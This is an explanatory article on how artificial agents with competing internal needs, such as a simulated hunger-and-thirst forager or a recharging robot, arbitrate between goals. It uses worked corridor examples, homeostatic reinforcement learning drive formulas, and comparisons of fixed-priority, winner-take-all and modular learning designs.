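# Motivational control and goal switching in artificial agents with competing needs

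## What an agent with competing needs has to decide

Motivational control is the part of an agent that determines which of its needs governs its behaviour at a given moment. Goal switching is the change from serving one need to serving another. Both matter for any agent with several needs but only one body, such as an animal that gets hungry and thirsty or a mobile robot that must both work and recharge. The subject belongs to the study of action selection, which Bryson, Prescott and Seth, in *Modeling Natural Action Selection*, describe as an agent's continuous problem of choosing what to do next. Competing needs complicate this problem because the right choice keeps changing with the agent's internal condition.

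### A forager in a corridor

A simulated forager lives in a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. Food is in cell 0, water is in cell 10, and neither runs out. The forager has two internal variables, energy and water, each ranging from 0 to 100. Every time step reduces both by one unit, whatever the forager does. In one step it can move to a neighbouring cell or, if it is at a resource, take one bite or one sip. A bite adds ten units of energy and a sip adds ten units of water, up to the maximum of 100, before the step's one-unit loss is subtracted. If either variable reaches 0, the forager dies.

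Energy and water are the forager's *needs*, the internal variables that it must keep near a target or within limits. The target is the *set point*, here 100 for both. The *deficit* is how far a need has fallen below its set point, so a forager with 60 units of energy has an energy deficit of 40. (In the older literature, some psychologists use "need" for the deficit itself.) The *goal* is the outcome that the forager is pursuing, such as reaching and eating food. *Arbitration* is the process that decides which need controls behaviour when several require action at once. In a program, this can be a single line of code that compares two deficits.

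The forager's *motivational state* is its internal condition, made up of its needs, their urgency and any current commitment, to the extent that these affect what it does. Two foragers can stand in the same cell with the same energy and water and still walk in opposite directions, because one is halfway through a trip to the pool. Someone watching only the corridor could not explain the difference. This is roughly why researchers posit such states. *Hedonic quality or reward?* (Lewis and Cañamero, 2016), a study of a robot that has to eat and drink, cites a textbook definition of motivations as internal states that scientists infer to explain why responses vary.

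With a need of this kind, the resource runs down by itself and has a set point, beyond which more of it brings no further benefit. Curiosity-type intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for novelty or learning, usually has no set point, so an agent can pursue it without ever being sated.

### Why travel makes switching costly

Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, distinguish *appetitive* behaviour, which is searching for and approaching a resource, from *consummatory* behaviour, which is using it. In Lewis and Cañamero's robot, seeking food includes wandering, scanning with the head, fixing the gaze on a red ball and walking towards it, but only eating reduces the robot's hunger.

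While travelling, the forager loses units of both needs and gains none. Suppose it takes *n* bites at each visit to the food and *n* sips at each visit to the pool. A full round lasts 20 + 2*n* steps, uses up that many units of each need, and restores 10*n* units of each. The forager therefore breaks even only if 10*n* ≥ 20 + 2*n*, or *n* ≥ 2.5. With two bites and two sips per round it loses four units of each need; with three of each it gains four. Doubling the distance doubles the minimum *n* to five. If food and water shared a cell, the forager could alternate bites and sips indefinitely at no disadvantage, so frequent switching is harmful because of the travel, not the change of goal itself.

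Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, find the same kind of minimum for a robot that shuttles between a charger and a work site. The robot must take on at least enough energy for the round trip, or it would have to turn back before doing any work.

### Three recurring decisions

The agent has to decide which need is most urgent. In the corridor, the larger deficit is a fair guide, but only because energy and water drain at the same rate. If water drained at two units a step and energy at one, a forager with 60 units of each would run out of water in 30 steps and energy in 60, so water would be more urgent even though the deficits were equal. Outside cues also matter, since visible food may justify a detour that remembered food would not.

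An agent with competing needs has to decide which one to act on, and in many models it acts on the most urgent. In *The Long-Term Efficacy of “Social Buffering” in Artificial Social Agents* (Khan and Cañamero, 2022), each of a simulated agent's deficits combines with the sight of a matching resource to give a motivation, and the strongest motivation determines the agent's behaviour. But a forager on its way to the pool might pass a crumb that takes only one step to eat. Eating it would be *opportunism*, which Lewis and Cañamero describe as consuming a resource that the agent may not need now but may not find later.

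An agent has to decide when to stop what it is doing. For a robot that recharges, Wawerla and Vaughan split this decision into how much energy to store before starting work and how low its energy may fall before it goes back to the charger. Robot builders commonly have the robot return at a fixed threshold and charge fully every time. Wawerla and Vaughan show that a full charge is not always best, because if work loses value with delay, a robot can gain more value by leaving the charger early. In their model, it should then work until it has just enough energy to get back or, in some cases, until it has none left, which a rescue mission might justify. They state that a robot's owner cares about the work done and not the robot's lifespan, but a forager whose task is survival cannot work until its energy runs out.

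### Dithering and excessive persistence

The simplest rule for the forager is to serve the need with the larger deficit at every step. The forager starts at the food with some deficit in both needs.

| Step | Place | Energy | Water | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | food | 40 | 42 | eats |
| 1 | food | 49 | 41 | leaves for the pool |
| 11 | pool | 39 | 31 | drinks |
| 12 | pool | 38 | 40 | leaves for the food |
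| 22 | food | 28 | 30 | eats |
| 23 | food | 37 | 29 | leaves for the pool |
| … | | | | |
| 66 | food | 4 | 6 | eats |
| 67 | food | 13 | 5 | leaves for the pool |
| 72 | cell 5 | 8 | 0 | dead |

Each choice in this log looks reasonable on its own. The forager always serves its larger deficit, yet it dies of thirst in a world with unlimited water. A single bite is enough to make the other deficit larger, but it restores less than the walk uses up. This is *dithering*, which means switching between goals so often that the time and energy spent starting each one cancel out the benefit.

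The natural fix is to make the forager finish what it started, for example with the rule "once eating, continue until the energy deficit is zero".

| Step | Place | Energy | Water | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | food | 40 | 42 | eats |
| 6 | food | 94 | 36 | eats |
| 7 | food | 99 | 35 | eats |
| 31 | food | 99 | 11 | eats (last moment to leave in time) |
| 42 | food | 99 | 0 | dead |

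The energy used in each step is subtracted after the forager eats, so its energy is never 100 at the end of a step and the stopping condition is never met. This bug is trivial, but it produces a general failure called *excessive persistence*, which means staying with a goal after its benefit has shrunk to almost nothing while another need runs down. A forager that stops eating once its energy is above 90 avoids this failure. It leaves the food at step 6, drinks its fill, and returns to the food at step 34 with 66 units of energy and 88 of water, more of both than it started with.

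In *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, Rohlfshagen and Bryson similarly argue that fixing an agent's attention on one problem for a while prevents dithering, but is also inefficient when taken to extremes. Their remedy is a form of latch, a rule that keeps a goal active past the point at which its need would first have triggered it.

### The two-resource problem

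The corridor is a version of the *two-resource problem*, the field's standard minimal test, in which an agent has two needs, each met by a different resource in a different place. The needs can differ in importance and do not have to be hunger and thirst. Khan and Cañamero's agents, for example, need energy and social contact, but only a lack of energy kills them.

Lewis and Cañamero ran the test on a small physical humanoid robot, a Nao, in an arena two metres square with red balls for food and green balls for drink. Each deficit grew by 0.1 every quarter of a second, and each bite or sip reduced it by 10. A robot that started with both deficits at 20 and consumed nothing would die after 3 minutes 20 seconds. They varied how strongly the sight of a resource boosted the matching motivation, using fixed settings of 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6. In an arena where both resources were easy to see, the robot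 survived the full six minutes in every run, and higher settings kept its needs closer to their set points.

Then they put a box in the middle, with food on one side and drink on the other. At the lowest setting the robot now almost always died, because it did not eat or drink for long enough before leaving. The middle setting did better, but the highest, which had been best in the easy arena, led to more deaths than the middle one. Excessive persistence is a likely reason, since persistence had risen with the setting in the easy arena. But a robot that responds more strongly to what it sees may also waste time on detours, and the death rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

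In the puzzle of Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, a donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty stands exactly midway between hay and water and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The forager faces the same tie when it is in cell 5 with 60 units of each need, and the tie persists as it moves because both needs drain equally fast.

A program that compares two equal needs will seldom freeze, because the comparison usually returns whichever need comes first in the list. A forager that steers by adding up two equal and opposite pulls does freeze, and dies after 60 steps. One that picks a direction at random at every step takes 25 steps on average to reach either end, while one that picks at random once and keeps going takes five. How the forager breaks the tie therefore hardly matters, provided that it does not choose again at each step.

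In *A survival task*, Nallapu and Alexandre (2018) build on both ideas in a simulated agent that gets hungry and thirsty in the game Minecraft. They draw on models of the basal ganglia, brain structures that help select actions. In these models, random noise determines which of two nearly equal options is selected. Once their agent selects a need, it sticks with it until eating or drinking changes that need's level.

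The simplest sensible rule, always serving the larger deficit, pushes the two deficits towards each other. Exact ties are still rare, but the forager keeps returning to near-ties, close to the ass's position. In the first log above, the deficits are never more than ten units apart.

### Where the work comes from

The psychologist Clark Hull proposed the first influential theory of the subject in 1943. He held that a departure from the body's optimal state produces a drive, which motivates behaviour that corrects the departure. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, notes that the theory also treats drive reduction as a central cause of learning. On this view, an animal learns to repeat what has relieved its hunger. The theory had trouble explaining behaviour that relieves no bodily deficit, such as seeking out excitement when rested and well fed.

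Ethology contributed the distinction between approaching and consuming. In the 1990s researchers began to build artificial animals, simulated or robotic, with internal variables. McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, supplied a simple rule for the two-resource problem that combines each deficit with the outside cue for its resource. Wawerla and Vaughan object that this rule reacts only to the present moment and, because it does not look ahead, fails to cope with what the agent loses by switching, a weakness the dithering forager shares.

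Keramati and Gutkin developed homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error instead of following a hand-written rule. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this method turns Hull's drive into a mathematical function that is lowest at the set point, and uses the fall in drive as the reward. The most recent candidates are agents built on language models, in which a model trained on text picks each action. Such an agent has no body, so it has to manage energy or water only if a designer has written them into its task.

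### Does the comparison need a common currency?

Saying that thirst is more urgent than hunger seems to presuppose a common scale for the two. In the corridor, the number of steps left before death would work as that scale. A common scale is much less obvious if the agent also needs safety, because it then has to decide how much hunger would justify a one-in-a-hundred chance of meeting a predator.

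The behavioural ecologists McNamara and Houston argued in 1986 that explaining behaviour by its evolutionary advantage requires a "common currency" for the costs and benefits of different actions. They proposed fitness, roughly an animal's success in leaving descendants. In *Pleasure the common currency*, the physiologist Cabanac (1992) argues that an animal with conflicting needs must rank them, which also requires a common currency, and he proposes that this currency is pleasure.

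Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, argues convincingly that these two accounts answer different questions. McNamara and Houston's currency is part of a scientist's description of the pattern in an animal's choices, while Cabanac's is supposed to exist inside the animal and help produce those choices. Evidence for the first kind of currency does not automatically support the second.

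The case for an inner currency rests partly on experiments. Shizgal and Conover, whom Spurrett discusses, let rats choose between tastes and direct electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats took account of what they gave up, and they valued the two rewards together at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover inferred that the brain must represent both rewards on a single dimension. McFarland and Sibly also argued in 1975 that because many needs must share one set of muscles, something has to bring those needs together before the muscles move.

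Spurrett reports that critics contest both arguments, and his own best counterexample is a sea slug. *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other slugs' eggs, but it does not eat its own eggs while laying them, because a hormone released during laying stops its mouth from moving. Reproduction always takes priority over feeding, which is good for the slug's fitness, but the slug never compares the value of the two. There is also little agreement on what the inner currency would be. Many neuroscientists now hold that wanting and liking are separable in the brain, which is a problem for the proposal that the currency is pleasure, and Spurrett concludes that at most one of the current proposals can be right.

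The slug shows that orderly behaviour is weak evidence for a common currency inside the agent. A forager with the rule "drink if water is below 30, otherwise eat" has no exchange rate between energy and water in its code, yet an observer could estimate one from a log of its behaviour. The slug does not rule out a common currency in other animals, and the rats are decent evidence that some animals have something like one, at least for rewards.

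## Turning internal variables into urgency

A designer who wants an agent to weigh hunger against thirst on one scale has to write that scale down as a formula. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat each need as one dimension of a space, so that the agent's internal condition is one point in it and the set points together are another. The drive measures how far apart the two points are:

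D = (Σ |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Each need's distance from its set point is raised to the power *n*, and the drive is the *m*-th root of the sum of these values. The drive is zero only when every need is at its set point. The reward for an outcome, such as a bite of food, is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

### What the exponents do

Suppose energy and water both have a set point of 5, and the agent has 1 unit of energy and 4 of water. Its deficits are 4 and 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive is √(4⁴ + 1⁴) = √257, or about 16.03. One unit of food cuts the energy deficit to 3 and the drive to √82, about 9.06, for a reward of 6.98. One unit of water removes the water deficit but only lowers the drive to √256 = 16, for a reward of 0.03. Other exponents give the same agent quite different priorities.

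| *n* | *m* | Drive | Reward for one unit of food | Reward for one unit of water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.12 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 16.03 | 6.98 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.03 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The power *n* makes large deficits count for more than small ones. The root *m* partly offsets this effect and makes the needs interact if it is greater than 1. If *a* is the energy deficit and *b* is the water deficit, the second derivative of the drive with respect to *a* has the same sign as (n/m − 1)aⁿ + (n − 1)bⁿ, and the mixed derivative with respect to *a* and *b* has the same sign as 1/m − 1.

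Keramati and Gutkin require *n* > *m* > 1, which makes the first expression positive and the second negative. Implementing the function requires checking which letter is the power and which is the root, because the notation varies between papers. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* writes the power as *m* and the root as *r*, but gives the condition as *m* > *n* > 1, which agrees with the 2014 paper only if *n* there means the root. The 2014 paper also mistakenly describes *n* = *m* = 1 as Euclidean distance, which requires *n* = *m* = 2.

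The choice of units matters as much as the exponents. If the designer recorded water in half-units, the water deficit of 1 would become 2, and with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 the reward for the same drink would rise from 0.03 to 0.49. The formula has no separate weights, so the units set the relative weight of each need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest a possible source for these weights in animals. They equate the drive with the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in a given state, and they regard the exponents and set points as products of evolution. A robot's designer has no such history to draw on and has to choose the relative weights.

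### Four properties and where they stop

Keramati and Gutkin chose their condition on the exponents so that the reward would match four patterns in animal behaviour. The first is that larger outcomes are more rewarding. When a rat has to work harder for each successive portion of food, it keeps going longer if the portions are bigger. In the formula, this pattern holds for any positive exponents, but only up to the set point. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the agent described above gets a reward of 0.03 from one unit of water. Two units give no reward, because they leave the agent as far above its set point as it was below. Three units give a reward of −0.46.

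The reward therefore rises and then falls as the outcome gets larger. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a test of their theory, because older models that multiply deprivation by outcome size predict a reward that rises in a straight line. The corridor forager can't overshoot, since its levels stop at 100. For an agent that can, the formula treats one unit too much as exactly as bad as one unit too little, which a designer may well want to change.

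Food is also worth more to a hungrier agent, provided *n* is greater than *m*. If energy is the only need in deficit, *n* = 4 and *m* = 2 make the drive the square of the deficit, so a unit of food is worth 7 at a deficit of 4 and only 1 at a deficit of 1. If *n* and *m* are equal, the drive equals the deficit and each unit is worth 1 however hungry the agent is. With *n* = 2 and *m* = 4, food is worth less to a hungrier agent, and a unit is worth 0.27 at a deficit of 4 but 1 at a deficit of 1.

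Risk aversion comes from the same curvature. Suppose the agent has an energy deficit of 4, no other deficit, and a choice between two units of food for certain and a coin toss between four units and none. The certain option lowers the drive from 16 to 4, a reward of 12, while the coin toss gives a reward of 16 or 0, an average of 8. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent that could stay in either of two compartments with the same average payoff learned to prefer the one whose payoff varied less.

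The drive function favours a certain two units over a coin toss for four or nothing. One explanation for this caution is that rare, severe deviations might be fatal. The preference is sensible near the set point, but it can fail when survival is at stake. If the agent will die tonight unless it gets four units, taking the certain two guarantees its death, while the coin toss gives it an even chance of surviving. The drive function still favours the certain option because it doesn't include the level at which the agent dies.

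The fourth property is that a strong need lowers the value of outcomes that serve a different need. This effect requires *m* > 1. Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus. In the example, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the unit of water that removes the whole water deficit is worth 1 if the agent has no energy deficit, 0.12 if that deficit is 2, and 0.03 if it is 4. The 2014 paper prints the inequality for this property with the wrong sign but describes the property correctly in the text.

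The same interaction weakens the punishment for overshooting a set point. The penalty for one unit of water too many is 1 if the agent's energy is at its set point, but only 0.03 if its energy deficit is 4. A designer therefore cannot rely on this drive function to keep one need within limits while another is severely unmet.

Nor does an agent need the fourth property in order to balance its needs. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network to control a simulated four-legged animal with two nutrients, which in the basic version both drained steadily. The animal died if either went too far above or below its set point. Their drive was the sum of the squared deviations, or *n* = 2 and *m* = 1, so the value of one nutrient did not depend on the level of the other. (With *m* = 1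 the drive splits into one term per need, which also suits designs that give each need its own learner.)

Yoshida and colleagues changed only the simulated metabolism and reproduced three patterns that biologists have recorded in animals on unbalanced diets. Changing the weights on the two nutrients also changed the simulated animal's long-term diet, so a designer can directly adjust the exchange rate between the nutrients.

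### Why maximising reward keeps the needs near their set points

Paying an agent for reducing its drive is useful only if the agent that collects the most reward is also the one that stays closest to its set points. Keramati and Gutkin prove that it is, provided that the agent discounts future reward, meaning that later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for each step of delay. If the drives along a path are D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, the discounted sum of rewards is

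(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. D₁, for example, contributes −D₁ + γD₁, which is −(1 − γ)D₁. If the path ends at the set point, the last drive is zero and the whole sum becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ depends only on where the agent starts, so the agent cannot change it. Because 1 − γ is positive, the path with the most reward is the one with the smallest discounted sum of later drives. Two three-step paths that start from a drive of 2 illustrate this.

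| Path | Drives | Rewards | Total reward, no discounting | Total reward, γ = 0.9 | Discounted later drives, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.0 |
| Detour | 2, 3, 1, 0 | −1, 2, 1 | 2 | 1.61 | 3.9 |

Without discounting, 1 − γ is zero and every path that ends at the set point earns exactly D₀. The detour earns as much as the direct path, and so would a path that took the agent close to starvation and back. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk in the hills, in which a later descent always cancels an earlier climb. They conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to keep its body stable, and offer this as an explanation of why animals discount.

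That conclusion seems too strong. The tie arises because the reward is a *change* in drive. An agent that received a penalty equal to its current drive at every step would prefer the direct path even without discounting, since the later drives add up to 1 on that path and to 4 on the detour.

A tie between optimal paths is also unlikely to lead a learner far from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could raise or lower its single internal variable by one unit at a time. Starting 30 units from the set point, it never strayed more than 40 units away in a million trials. A similar boundary appeared when they started the agent at the set point and switched discounting off. A learner that begins by moving at random usually turns back before it gets far, and once it has been punished for a step away from the set point, it is less likely to repeat that step.

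The equivalence has a close relation to *reward shaping*, a technique in which a designer adds a bonus for progress to help an agent learn faster. Ng and co-workers showed in 1999 that such a bonus leaves the best policy (the best rule for choosing actions) unchanged if it equals γ times the score of the new state minus the score of the old one, for any way of scoring states. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* notes the connection without working it out. If the score of a state is minus its drive, the bonus is D(before) − γD(after), and the fall in drive can be rewritten as

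D(before) − D(after) = [D(before) − γD(after)] − (1 − γ)D(after)

The part in square brackets is the shaping bonus, which cannot change the best policy. The remaining term, a small penalty on whatever drive is left, determines that policy. Without discounting, this penalty disappears and only the bonus remains, so every path earns the same total reward. The bonus still makes learning easier. With it, a starving agent receives a positive reward for its first bite, whereas an agent that is only penalized for its remaining drive still receives a penalty, just a slightly smaller one.

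The proof assumes a path that ends at the set point, which is unrealistic for an agent that keeps getting hungry. In *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues object that the levels in the original model stay constant when the agent does nothing, so the agent can reach the set point once and never act again.

They let the levels change continuously and extend the equivalence to continuous time and an endless future. This works because limits on the levels also limit the drive, and discounting shrinks even the largest possible drive to almost nothing if it is far enough ahead. A later simulation paper, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), reports that an agent with two hidden resources, different set points and a need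 for rest learned to regulate itself under these conditions.

If an episode stops somewhere else, the sum has one more term, the final drive, which counts against the agent exactly as if it had stayed at that drive for ever. This is an advantage when the agent can die. If the reward were simply minus the drive at each step, death would end the penalties, and a badly deprived agent could do better by dying early. With drive reduction as the reward, dying at a high drive carries the same penalty as living at that drive for ever. The disadvantage appears in short training episodes. With γ = 0.9, the last drive weighs ten times as much as it would if the episode continued, so the agent has an incentive to reduce its drive just before the end.

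### Adding what the agent can see

Keramati and Gutkin's formula has no term for the sight or smell of a resource. In their theory, the agent learns to value such cues when they predict a fall in drive. Taste also works as a prediction. They calculate the reward from the effect that the agent expects based on the taste, so the reward comes before the food changes the internal variable. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth, but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach.

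Agents with hand-written rules usually factor the cue directly into each need's urgency. For example, an agent might have a hunger deficit of 0.9 and a thirst deficit of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It sees water, with a cue strength of 0.8, but no food.

| Rule for urgency | Hunger | Thirst | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| deficit | 0.9 | 0.2 | looks for food |
| deficit + cue | 0.9 | 1.0 | drinks |
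| deficit × cue | 0 | 0.16 | drinks |
| deficit × (1 + cue) | 0.9 | 0.36 | looks for food |

Using the deficit alone gives a good answer here, but it leaves no room for opportunism.

Adding the cue solves that problem but creates a worse one, because a strong enough cue can trigger behaviour without any need. An agent with no energy deficit would have an urgency of 1 for eating if food were right in front of it. In *A Model for Combination of External and Internal Stimuli*, González Pérez, Negrete Martínez and colleagues compared ten earlier action-selection mechanisms and found that seven added the inputs together. They describe the resulting behaviour as more reactive than motivated.

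Multiplying the deficit by the cue prevents the agent from eating without hunger, since a deficit of zero gives an urgency of zero whatever the agent sees. But if no food is in sight, the cue is zero, so the urgency of eating is also zero, even if the agent is about to starve. The agent therefore cannot start looking for food just when it needs to. A robot with a nearly empty battery and no charger in view would have the same problem.

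González Pérez and colleagues keep the multiplication but add a constant, alpha, between 0 and 1. Leaving out a further term that starts at zero, their rule is

urgency = deficit × (alpha + weighted sum of cues)

When alpha is 0, this is pure multiplication. When alpha is above 0, an unmet need has some urgency even if no matching resource is in sight, but a satisfied need still has none. In the example above, hunger becomes more urgent than thirst once alpha exceeds about 0.23.

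They tested the rule on a simulated robot in much the same situation, with strong hunger, little thirst, and water but no food in view. With alpha at 0, the robot went to drink while its hunger kept growing. With alpha close to 1, it explored to find food. They show one trajectory for each setting, which demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how much time the search saves on average.

In *Action Selection Properties in a Software Simulated Agent*, a companion paper on the same robot, Gershenson García, González Pérez and Negrete Martínez explain that extreme hunger, thirst or fatigue reduces the robot's strength, which shortens its steps, and its "lucidity", which shortens its range of vision. A robot that neglects its hunger because it sees no food would therefore become less and less likely to see any. A robot that only wanders would probably also search less efficiently, because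 wandering is random whereas exploring follows a straight line.

A high alpha also has a drawback, because it makes cues matter relatively less and the agent may walk past water it will soon need. González Pérez and colleagues propose that the agent learn a separate alpha for each behaviour. This seems reasonable, since passing up a resource matters more when it is hard to find again.

### Set points that move

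So far the set points have been constant. Homeostasis in the strict sense defends fixed set points, whereas *allostasis* prepares for future demands, often by changing the set points. Preparation doesn't always require such a change. In one experiment, rats received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal.

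Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response with a fixed set point. Warming up in advance reduced the total discounted deviation over the following hours, so the agent earned more reward. Anticipatory behaviour therefore does not prove that an agent's set points have moved.

A designer who gives an agent extra reward for eating, perhaps to speed up training, can also raise its set point by accident. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a constant bonus *T* to the reward for very tasty food. If the drive is the squared deviation from the set point and each bite adds *K* units, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*). With a set point of 5, one-unit bites and a bonus of 2, the agent eats until its level is 6 instead of 5.

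Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, moves the set point deliberately. He simulated groups of six agents with the same two needs as Khan and Cañamero's, and calculated the urgency of each need with the last rule in the table above. A stress signal modelled on the hormone cortisol rises when the agent's deviations from its set points are large compared with the resources it can see. In some agents, a rise in this signal lowers the energy set point by twice the size of the rise. When the signal is steady, the set point drifts back towards its normal 0.7.

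Suppose an agent has 0.4 units of energy and its stress signal rises by 0.05, which lowers its set point from 0.7 to 0.6. Its energy deficit shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2, so with the same food in view, the urgency of eating drops by a third, although the agent has eaten nothing. This could easily be fatal if it continued, since the set point could follow the energy level down until a starving agent had no deficit. Khan prevents this by not letting the set point fall below 0.5.

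The agents lived in three kinds of world. One always had four food items, another cycled gradually between four and one, and the third jumped between four and one every 2,000 steps. Khan ran each combination of agent and world 24 times for 30,000 steps. Agents with a moving energy set point lived about 13% longer on average than agents with fixed set points, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.3% to 26%. Agents that also had an oxytocin-like signal, which rose when they groomed each other, lived about 29% longer than those with fixed set points. The advantage grew as the food supply became more variable.

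The 13% figure is the relevant one for moving set points. The 29% figure also reflects other effects of the oxytocin-like signal, which raised the stress level at which agents became aggressive and made differences in rank matter less. Khan reports an average of 0.449 for that stress threshold in the most variable world, but his equation does not allow a value below 0.5. Counting dead agents as zeros might explain the discrepancy.

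The results for stability are weaker. Khan measured how far the agents' needs were from their set points, and only the agents with both signals did significantly better than those with fixed set points. The agents with just a moving energy set point did not differ significantly from either group, though this test used far fewer data points than the length-of-life test. The measure also favours agents with moving set points, because such an agent can reduce its deviation by lowering the target instead of finding food. Length of life does not have this flaw, because Khan measured it as the time an agent's energy stayed above zero.

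Khan's agents also adjust their set points without penalty. He acknowledges that most accounts of allostasis include some wear and tear from constant adaptation, and he plans to add this to the model. The interval for the benefit starts at 0.3%, so even a small penalty could cancel it.

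## Deciding which need controls behaviour

An agent that has an urgency for each need must still decide what to do, because it can take only one action at a time. A designer can settle conflicts between needs by ranking them in advance, comparing their urgencies at every step, merging them into one reward before the agent starts to learn, or giving each need its own learner and combining the scores that the learners assign to each action.

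### Fixed priorities

Under fixed priorities, the agent always serves the highest-ranked active need. The rule "drink if water is below 30, otherwise eat" ranks water above energy. The corridor forager dies under this rule when it starts at the food with 60 units each of water and energy, even though the rule looks cautious.

| Step | Place | Energy | Water | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
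| 0 | food | 60 | 60 | eats |
| 31 | food | 99 | 29 | leaves for the pool |
| 41 | pool | 89 | 19 | drinks |
| 43 | pool | 87 | 37 | leaves for the food |
| 51 | cell 2 | 79 | 29 | turns back |
| 59 | pool | 71 | 21 | drinks |
| 60 | pool | 70 | 30 | leaves for the food |
| 61 | cell 9 | 69 | 29 | turns back |
| … | | | | |
| 130 | cell 3 | 0 | 30 | dead |

The forager stops drinking as soon as its water is back to 30. Its last sip starts from at most 29 units and adds a net nine, so it sets off with no more than 38 and falls below 30 again before it reaches the food. Moving the threshold does not help, because the last sip always adds less than the walk uses. If energy is ranked first, the forager dies of thirst instead of starving. It needs a separate, higher level at which to stop drinking, which is a matter of persistence.

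Fixed priorities work much better when the top need is rarely active and the agent can deal with it quickly. In *Integration of navigation and action selection functionalities in a computational model*, Girard, Filliat and colleagues give a simulated robot a reflex that overrides every other decision when the robot gets too close to an obstacle. The reflex ends once the robot has moved away, so it can't keep the other needs from being met, as thirst does in the corridor. Anyone who reads a ranked list can also tell which need will win.

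### The largest deficit wins

A *winner-take-all* rule gives full control to the need with the highest score, often the one with the largest deficit. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule in a simulated robot that needs drink, food and play. The three needs share a set point but decay at different rates. The robot asks for whatever it lacks most with one of three babbled words, and a person learns to respond with a drink, a cookie or a teddy bear. The rule suits this robot because the person brings the object, so the robot can switch needs without penalty.

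Under the same rule, the dithering corridor forager died at step 72, and starting with more energy and water only delays its death. A forager that starts with 88 units of energy and 90 of water, instead of 40 and 42, loses 12 units of each in every 22-step round, so it is down to 40 and 42 after four rounds and dies at step 160.

Winner-take-all also takes no account of the second-largest deficit. Suppose there is a second food supply next to the pool, and the forager is in cell 4 with 50 units of energy and 52 of water. Energy has the larger deficit and the nearest food is in cell 0, so the forager goes there, takes one bite and then walks to the pool. It arrives at step 15 with 45 units of energy and 37 of water. If it had gone straight to the pool, it could have alternated bites and sips from step 6 and would have had 85 units of energy and 77 of water by step 15. The forager misses this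 option because the rule makes it pick a need before it looks for a resource.

### Merging the needs into one reward

A *monolithic* agent has one learner for all its needs. The designer sets how competing needs are weighed through the reward, which is usually the reduction in a single drive that combines every need, as in Yoshida and colleagues' simulated animal. Because the learner also counts later rewards, it can discover that leaving the food after one bite leads to a worse state twenty steps later, so the designer doesn't have to write a rule against dithering between needs.

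When a single learner handles all the needs, the designer must decide before training how much each need counts against the others. The learner must also work out how every combination of need levels and surroundings relates to one overall value, and the number of combinations multiplies as needs are added. A *modular* agent has a separate learner for each need, and conflicts between needs are resolved only when the agent chooses an action.

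Each learner in such an agent estimates an *action value*, or Q-value, for each action. This is the total discounted reward the learner predicts if the agent takes that action now. The agent adds up the learners' values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum.

### One network against four

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a grid world with four resources, one centred in each corner. The agent started in the middle and could move in four directions. It saw how much of each resource lay in the nine cells around it and sensed its four internal levels. Each level began at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step, and each move added whatever resource was in the new cell. The resources never ran out, and each run was a single episode of 30,000 steps.

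The monolithic agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values. Its reward was the decrease in Keramati and Gutkin's drive function, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2. The modular agent had four such networks, each rewarded for only one need, but all four received the same full input as the single network. Dulberg and colleagues made the four networks smaller so that both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. They used a discount factor of 0.5 for both because the single network did best with it.

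Learning agents usually need to *explore*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. Both agents began by acting entirely at random and ended by acting at random 1% of the time. Dulberg and colleagues varied how long this reduction took, from 1 step to 10,000. The single network kept its needs closer to their set points when it explored for longer. The length made almost no difference to the four networks, which did at least as well as the best single networks even when the reduction took only one step.

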